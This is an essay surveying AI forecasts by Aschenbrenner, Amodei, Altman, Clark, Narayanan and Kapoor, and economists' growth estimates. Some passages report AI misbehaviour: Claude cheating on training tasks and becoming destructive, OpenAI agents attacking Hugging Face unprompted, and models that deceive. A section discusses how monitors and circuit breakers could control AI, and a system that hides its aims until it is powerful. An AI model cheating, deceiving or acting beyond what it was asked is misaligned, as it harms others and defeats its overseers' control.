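Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast assumed that sales would keep doubling every six months, an extrapolation he called very naive. In January 2025, Microsoft reported AI sales at an annual rate of $13 billion, up 175% from a year earlier. If they kept growing at that pace, Microsoft's AI sales would reach $100 billion a year in early 2027.

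In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with arguing that natural gas would power the new data centres despite the companies' climate pledges. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a single planned site. Aschenbrenner's case against building data centres in the Gulf monarchies had less effect. He had asked whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, but developers have since begun work there on Stargate UAE, a site planned to reach five gigawatts.

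His best technical forecast was that a little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, might teach models to plan, check their work and correct mistakes over long stretches. He wrote this in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. As a former OpenAI employee he was well placed to predict such a model, but he also saw that this kind of reasoning would help turn chatbots into agents.

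Outsiders can't check whether China stole key breakthroughs, since neither spies nor the companies they steal from have much reason to publicise a theft. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training reasoning models, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets. DeepSeek's speed suggests that even good security might give them a much shorter lead, because researchers elsewhere can often work out an idea once they know it works.

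The date he forecast for AGI is still a year away. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny, and the superforecasters' median for a broader milestone is still 2047. But the AI Futures Project again expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to turn "somber" in 2026 or 2027 and then start a government project. The Commerce Department's order shows that officials are willing to act abruptly. But they controlled access to only one company's models, for 18 days, and the leading companies still do their research separately.

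## What the heads of AI companies argued in public

Aschenbrenner published his essays after leaving OpenAI, while the heads of the leading AI companies made their own case in office. They did so mostly in long essays on personal websites, for readers who had probably never heard of Karnofsky. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the most detailed ones. He first wrote about the benefits of AI, and two years later he was asking governments to help slow the industry down.

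### A country of geniuses

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what the world might look like if everything went right. He thinks the term AGI has gathered too much hype, so he writes of "powerful AI" instead. By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do remotely by computer, better than the best people. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people and operate laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

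He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he did not argue for a date. He wanted to know what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after it arrived. He rejected both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little.

To find an answer in between, he borrowed an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei proposes to study the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He lists what might run short once intelligence is plentiful:

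- time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed
- data, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than accelerator results to test them with
- predictability, because even a superintelligence could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead
- permission, because laws, habits and governments change slowly
- room within the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first, and AI to gradually find ways around most of them. For example, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

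In a footnote, Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thought this would probably happen but matter less than people imagine, because the other limits would still slow science. Davidson and Aschenbrenner treat that feedback loop as the main mechanism. Amodei's 2024 argument required only a very large number of very good researchers, so it was closer to Karnofsky's PASTA.

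### Why biology might go ten times faster

Amodei's best-known forecast is the "compressed 21st century". He expects biology and medicine to make as much progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives as human researchers would have made in 50 to 100 years. He has in mind a virtual biologist that chooses problems, invents methods and tells people or robots which experiments to run, rather than a tool for analysing data.

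He thinks that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. If many more talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years' worth of them.

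Amodei's factor of ten is a guess, which he supports with the history of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, so skill seems to matter more than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody thought promising, so money was probably not the main constraint. Some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to use it for gene editing. He also thinks most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

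He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because experiments take time and some have to follow others. More projects can run in parallel, but each still needs several rounds of experiments, and each round takes a minimum amount of time. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are less of an obstacle than they seem. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge trial. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. If a good drug needs about a year from start to finish, a decade leaves time for several attempts.

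Amodei's CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they belong to a bacterial immune system until 2007. Researchers turned that system into a programmable tool in 2012. An important clue to its immune function came from matching the DNA between the repeats to known viruses, which required databases of viral DNA that were still growing. Cleverer scientists might have saved some of those 25 years, but for much of that time researchers were also short of data, which is one of the limits Amodei lists.

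The calculation also depends on how fast the rest of biology advances. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at today's pace. Overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, which gives about 28 to 55 years' worth in the same period. If the slower half has to be finished before the discoveries are any use, progress would be less than twice as fast. Amodei expects everything else in biology and medicine to follow from the discoveries, but he gives less evidence for this than for the discoveries themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse's similar figure was an average for all technology, so it did not depend on medicine advancing at the same rate.

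### Health and income instead of galaxies

Amodei writes that such a decade could, among other things, make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, prevent Alzheimer's, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He regards much of this as existing trends continuing faster, but some of his numbers do not quite follow from those trends. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% over a century, but he considers reductions of 95% or more possible. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but he acknowledges that this was mostly because fewer children died.

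He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend so much on human institutions. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he thinks would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, the $2,000 he gives for the region would grow to only about $5,000 after five years, but to about $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level. Population growth would lower both figures.

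Karnofsky's case ended with stable civilisations spread across the galaxy and societies of digital people. Amodei deliberately left such things out because he thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made readers take the subject less seriously and brought in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable. He considered mind uploading almost certainly possible in principle but expected it to take longer than the decade he was describing. Near the end, though, he compared his hopes to the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, and apologised in a footnote for breaking his own rule.

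A decade of great medical progress would matter even to people with no opinion about the distant future, but it would not be pivotal in Karnofsky's sense, because it need not settle anything about that future. Amodei comes closest to calling the period pivotal when he writes about politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy, and he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and offer its benefits to countries that cooperate. He hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, although Amodei gives more attention to the incentives for cooperating.

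### Altman's gentler version

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days from then would be between March 2030 and December 2032. His reason was that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had kept improving predictably as developers put more resources into it. He called for far more chips and energy, arguing that if AI were scarce, it would mostly serve the rich and countries might go to war over it.

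In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started. AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. Robots might later build more robots and data centres, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity to run it. Altman mentioned space colonies but stressed how normal life would feel, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. He said much less than Amodei about what could slow this progress. He asked the industry to solve alignment, the problem of making AI act on what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

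That October, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set the company the goals of building an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and one that could work as a full AI researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made claims more like Amodei's, telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade.

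### Fifty million geniuses as a threat

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, returned to his country of geniuses and asked what a national security adviser should fear from it. He imagined 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. They might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it might put most people out of work, or change society so fast that society became unstable in unforeseen ways.

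On the first danger, he disagrees both with people who think AI could never turn on its makers and with people who think it inevitably will. He doubts that training must produce a single-minded pursuit of power, because models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. But some of those personalities could be dangerous. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where it could cheat. Claude cheated and became destructive in other ways, apparently because it had come to regard itself as a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks better.

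On terrorism, he argues that skill and the wish to kill rarely occur together. A person who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the patience and training. An AI system that guided anyone through the process step by step would remove that protection.

He now used the feedback loop in AI research, which had been in a footnote in 2024, to support his dates. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought that within one or two years one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself. He gave a similar date for powerful AI. To deal with the dangers, he asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests, a ban on selling advanced chips to China, and higher taxes on extreme wealth.

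He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would continue, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought chip controls could at best hold those countries back for a few years, and democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

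### From disclosure to a speed limit

By June, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* starts from the gap between fast technology and slow legislatures. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for compulsory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research. Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique of that framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that OpenAI was most specific about letting federal law override state law, and much vaguer about the tests, thresholds and assessors that everything else depended on.

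In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

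He thought the pause people had called for in 2023 would have achieved little then, because studying the dangers of those early models would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He thought an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, like the access some bank supervisors have at banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once.

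Amodei's two reasons show that the danger had grown, but they do not remove his January objection that rivals would not slow down too. He argues that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown, but China's best models are only about seven months behind, by the estimate the AI Futures Project used. If the democracies slowed by a year or two on their own, they would probably lose the lead, unless a chip shortage slowed China by a similar amount. Much therefore depends on the third step, which he wants only "to the extent this is possible".

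The limits he listed in 2024 give another reason for caution that he could have used. Few of them apply to cyberattacks, which don't have to wait for cells to grow or for a regulator's permission. If intelligence meets fewer obstacles in hacking than in medicine, harm from cyberattacks will tend to come before new cures.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

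A fixed wait would be useful in an intelligence explosion because no company could go through more than about four to six such generations a year, however fast research became. The faster AI progressed, the more the rule would slow it. But the wait would limit only the number of steps, not their size, and someone would have to define "much stronger". Gaining even one year this way would also take four to six waits.

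Anthropic applied a little of this to itself. It postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to strengthen its security first, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported the September call. But the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

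### A singularity announced to bankers

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told economists and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He published the text of the lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

Amodei and Clark have used the word "singularity" differently. In 2024 Amodei used it to mean the world being transformed within days, which he considered impossible. Clark uses it to mean AI speeding up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up. He quoted the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who forecast in 1993 that machines smarter than people would create still smarter ones, ever faster. Anthropic's leaders had evidently become less worried about sounding like science fiction.

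For about fifty years, most countries have employed more and more researchers and got less from each of them, a problem economists know well. Clark thinks AI can reverse this by doing the research itself. Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026) reports that he compared the world's ten million or so researchers with a possible billion virtual scientists. As evidence he listed AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture. He also mentioned viruses that researchers had designed with AI and laboratory equipment that AI could operate remotely.

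These examples are impressive, but they do not measure the pace of science as a whole. They show that AI has begun to contribute at the frontier of several fields, which is less than Vinge predicted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) notes that the wider economic benefits remain uncertain, and an IMF staff paper predicts that they will depend on infrastructure and on how widely people adopt AI.

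In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. On a panel the day before his lecture, he compared AI to a Formula 1 race at night in cars that may have no brakes. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* that Clark complained his children's toys were more strictly regulated than the superintelligence he worked on.

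| Statement | Date | Mechanism | Promised benefit | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | superintelligence in a few thousand days | more computing power | shared prosperity | more chips and energy |
| Amodei, October 2024 | powerful AI as early as 2026 | millions of virtual researchers | 50 to 100 years of medicine in 5 to 10 | a lead for democracies, and wide access |
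| Altman, June 2025 | takeoff already under way | AI that helps AI research, then robots | abundant intelligence and energy | alignment, then cheap access |
| Amodei, January 2026 | perhaps 1 to 2 years | AI that builds AI | a century of progress in a decade | disclosure laws and chip controls |
| Amodei, September to November 2026 | dangerous swarms in 6 to 12 months | AI that builds AI | cures for most major diseases | evaluators, limits and a waiting period |
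| Clark, October 2026 | singularity already begun | AI that does science | faster science, better health and more free time | preparation, stricter rules and slowing down if necessary |

### Which predictions have come due

Altman's short-range forecasts have been fairly accurate. He wrote in June 2025 that agents able to do real intellectual work had arrived, and coding agents came into wide use that year. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, and it has done so most clearly in mathematics. He forecast robots that do useful tasks in the real world for 2027.

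Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was 2026, and AI now meets parts of his definition. It has solved open mathematical problems and can write large programs by itself. Chan and colleagues' estimate suggests that one company's chips can already run millions of copies of it. But his definition also requires AI to outdo the best people at every kind of remote work, and in August Cotra thought it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

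Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has also moved. In October 2024 it was 2026, which was then less than 15 months away. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years off, and said he was repeating his earlier view. He has always added that it might take longer, so no date could prove him wrong. His claim that one generation of AI might build the next without human help by about January 2028 is more informative.

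Some promises became less conditional as he repeated them. In 2024 he described 20% growth as a dream for developing countries. In January 2026 he recalled having suggested that growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible, but did not say where. He originally counted the 5 to 10 years for curing diseases from the arrival of powerful AI, but in September 2026 he counted them from the present. That puts the cures between 2031 and 2036, almost exactly the schedule he had called aggressive two years earlier.

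In January he set one target for Anthropic itself, which he thought feasible during 2026. It was to train Claude so that it almost never went against the spirit of its constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. In September he acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. These are some evidence that Anthropic is missing the target, but "almost never" is too vague to be sure.

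It is too early to judge Amodei's prediction of a compressed century. Clark pointed out that drugs designed largely by AI are already in trials, but a few drugs would not show that biology as a whole is moving faster. A better test, based on Amodei's own reasoning, is whether biologists start making about ten discoveries as important as CRISPR each year, up from about one now.

### Authors with a product to sell

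These executives lead companies that stand to gain if investors and governments believe that powerful AI is close. Amodei raised this problem himself in 2024. He wrote that Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. He thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting what you sell, and he disliked hearing company leaders talk like prophets leading people to salvation. He wrote at length about the benefits anyway because he thought people needed hope as well as fear.

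Warnings can also help a company, because a model that might take over the internet sounds like a powerful product. Quartz took Amodei's January essay to be partly a positioning statement, and Axios called Anthropic's announcements about self-improving AI "a positioning play". A slowdown could also favour whichever company is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf welcomes the admission that competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

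Commercial interest probably doesn't fully explain the early dates. Kokotajlo gave up a job at OpenAI and has no model to sell, yet his dates are about as early. An interest in a conclusion also doesn't make the argument for it wrong, and readers can check what Amodei wrote about CRISPR or cancer regardless of his financial interests.

This interest matters more when he asks people to trust him. In January he based his confidence partly on what he had seen inside Anthropic, including how the models planned for the next few months were shaping up. Outsiders could not check this. His proposal for embedded evaluators could help if they are free to publish what they find. His support for binding rules is also better evidence of sincerity than any forecast, because such rules would slow Anthropic down and cost it money. So far Anthropic has accepted a delay of about six weeks, and the laws he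 wants would slow its competitors as well.

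## The argument that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

Amodei expects laws, habits and slow experiments to hold AI back for a few years. Other writers expect such obstacles to last for decades, however capable AI becomes. The best-known statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there.

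Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to change most people's work, but not suddenly, and they think people should treat it as a tool they can keep control of, not as something like a new species. "AI as Normal Technology" conflicts less with Karnofsky's dates than with forecasts of an explosion within a few years, because a transformation that took several decades could still fit into this century. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to say what comes after the world they describe. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully thought about factories but not about computers.

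### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from the applications developers build with them, and both from adoption, which is people and firms using those applications. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, may also require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into two stages. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed.

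| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | language models | computing costs, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | an AI code editor | learning from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | individuals who create simple apps with AI | the time people need to change how they work |
| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | changes to organisations, laws and social norms |

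Applications can take far longer to develop than the methods behind them. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more places and so collect better data. That took more than two decades because developers had to expand gradually for safety. In many other jobs, the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of a firm's staff, so AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

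Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

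Their main historical comparison is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned the shafts and belts that drove every machine. Owners who only replaced that engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

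The comparison shows that organisations can take decades to make good use of a technology, but not that AI will take as long. Factory owners had to wait for power lines and replace expensive buildings, while any office with an internet connection can get a new AI model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a model doesn't mean that people use it. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

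They think their conclusion would hold even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, because a software intelligence explosion inside one company would leave courts, hospitals and regulators working at their usual pace. They also expect the work left to automate to keep changing. Once machines do a task cheaply, it accounts for less of the economy's value, and people turn to work that machines cannot yet do.

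### Keeping control

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of advanced AI without any scientific breakthrough. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which they say people have always gained through tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI. In chess, the person adds almost nothing to the machine, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

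If that is right, supervisors can control AI without having to outwit a superior mind. They can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, limit what it can access, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying and checking the work of AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They think firms will pay for this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth having. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

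Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI with dangerous aims. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A more cunning system might behave well until it had enough power to pursue its own aims. The two acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem. They argue that developers can detect deception by looking inside a model and by using better AI.

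This argument applies best to a hospital or bank that can try a system on small jobs first. It applies less well to the companies that build AI, which use their strongest models before any customer has tested them. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July consisted of OpenAI's own agents, and the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting them. The essay also leaves out military AI, which is central to Aschenbrenner's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers can accept their economic argument without accepting their views on safety, and many readers have done so.

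### What they have revised and defended

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they had written so little about recursive self-improvement. They do not think it would lead to superintelligence, because AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In a footnote, however, they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about the thesis as a whole, not just by a few years.

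Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at first attributed the impression that AI is spreading so fast to a bias that makes any current change feel bigger than past ones. They now think the impression has a real basis. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to save up for a computer and learned gradually, whereas people today have to decide whether to use each new AI capability as soon as they hear of it.

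The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan on safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its risks might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied later the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They said their argument about misuse had never relied on slow diffusion, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In their view, safety from attack depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

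They would still rather strengthen defences than restrict AI. Openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones, so limits on access can provide only a short delay. Governments could use that time to pay people who find security flaws or to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This position is consistent with the 2025 essay, but it limits what the electricity comparison can show, because the 40 years that factories took to reorganise are not evidence of how soon a criminal could use AI.

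By May, Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted that agents could work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, shows them defending their view of the consequences. In June they argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. In August they used two case studies to argue that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The August claim matters more to their thesis, because they say automated AI research would make them more likely to be wrong.

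### Acemoglu's estimate

Economists have tried to calculate how much AI will add to output. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, is the published version. He starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings on individual tasks to the productivity of a whole economy. Suppose a firm spends a tenth of its costs on a task and AI makes that task a fifth cheaper. The firm's total costs then fall by 2%. For the whole economy, the same reasoning gives:

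gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

≈ 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

The 4.6% is the product of estimates from two studies. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) judged which tasks language models could speed up substantially, and by their ratings about 20% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of exposed tasks.

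The 14.4% comes from experiments with early AI assistants. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by about 40%. In another, an assistant helped customer-service staff resolve about 14% more problems an hour. Acemoglu took the average, 27%, as the saving on labour. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks concerned, so the saving on total cost is 14.4%. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

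An earlier draft gave 0.71% instead of 0.66%. Tyler Cowen stressed in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that the 0.71% was the total for a decade, or about 0.07% a year. He thought a gain ten times as large, 0.71 percentage points every year, was plausible.

The 23% is the most outdated of these numbers. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, which often required a firm to build a system for each job, whereas language models can do many jobs without being rebuilt. Language models have also become far cheaper to run. If all the exposed tasks were worth automating, Acemoglu's estimated gain would rise to about 2.9% over the decade. His figure for savings is also outdated, because it comes from people who used a chatbot or an assistant, not from agents that finish jobs by themselves.

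Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's formula to newer studies of exposure and costs and estimated a productivity gain of about 1.5% by 2035, more than double his figure but still small. Even if AI halved the cost of half of all tasks within ten years, the formula would give a gain of 25%, or a little over two percentage points of extra growth a year. That would roughly double American growth, which is still far from explosive. No update of Acemoglu's inputs can produce explosive growth, because the formula counts only savings on work people already do.

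### Why the slowest tasks hold back the rest

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, takes the possibility of full automation more seriously but still expects the effects to come slowly. He points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), few people in 1970 who heard that computing would become that cheap would have guessed that the American economy would go on growing by about 2% a year.

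Jones's explanation is weak links. Most production needs many tasks to go right, and excellence at one does not make up for failure at another. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can do matrix calculations at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing.

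In economists' terms, weak links mean an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1, as in the argument that AI researchers would run short of compute. If σ is 0.5, and output and the productivity of every task both start at 1, then

output = 1 ÷ (the sum of each task's cost share ÷ its productivity)

Suppose AI makes half the tasks, by cost share, infinitely productive and leaves the others unchanged. The automated half then adds nothing to the sum, the other half adds 0.5, and output is 1 ÷ 0.5, or twice what it was. If AI does the same for nine tenths of the tasks, output is 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten times what it was.

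| Share of tasks made infinitely productive | Output if the other tasks stay as they were | Output if freed workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the share of software in US GDP | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last column assumes that people initially did all the work and are equally good at whatever remains. Binder's argument about automated factories also relied on workers moving to the remaining tasks. Such movement makes weak links much less of a constraint, but an unemployed translator cannot quickly become a surgeon, so the true figure probably lies between the columns.

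In both columns, most of the gain comes at the end. Doubling output over twenty years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot by historical standards but much less than MacAskill or Cotra expects. If AI automates the last tenth as well, the formula no longer limits output, which then depends on something outside the formula, such as energy or raw materials.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, built a model in which firms gradually automate the production of both goods and ideas. They first examined American history and found that, for a given task, machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so an economy gains mainly by moving work from people to machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that automation accounted for about half of past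 growth.

In the model's projections, growth speeds up, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would otherwise have been, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100.

These dates depend heavily on the pace of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. At that rate the economy would double in less than six years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's account sensible but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner.

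Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how soon AI will do the last tasks. Someone who expects AI to do nine tenths of tasks by 2035 and the rest by 2040 will predict an explosion, while someone who expects the last tenth to take a century will predict a long period of good growth. Jones's history supports slow change because people have always kept some of the tasks. Proponents answer that AGI, by most definitions, could do nearly all intellectual tasks, and that robots could take over the physical ones. The history of computers doesn't show which side is right, because no earlier machine could do most of what people do.

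### What the proponents answer

Some proponents reject Acemoglu's question. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* complains that he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but dismisses the most important ways AI could affect it in a single sentence. His estimate leaves out new drugs, new materials and better AI models, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of the change to come from new inventions. This criticism is right about how people have used the 0.66% figure. The figure is an estimate of how much early AI tools might save on existing work, and we can infer little from it about AI that does research.

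The objection is less effective against Jones and Tonetti, whose model includes research and gives it weak links too. The clinical trials MacAskill mentioned would be one such link.

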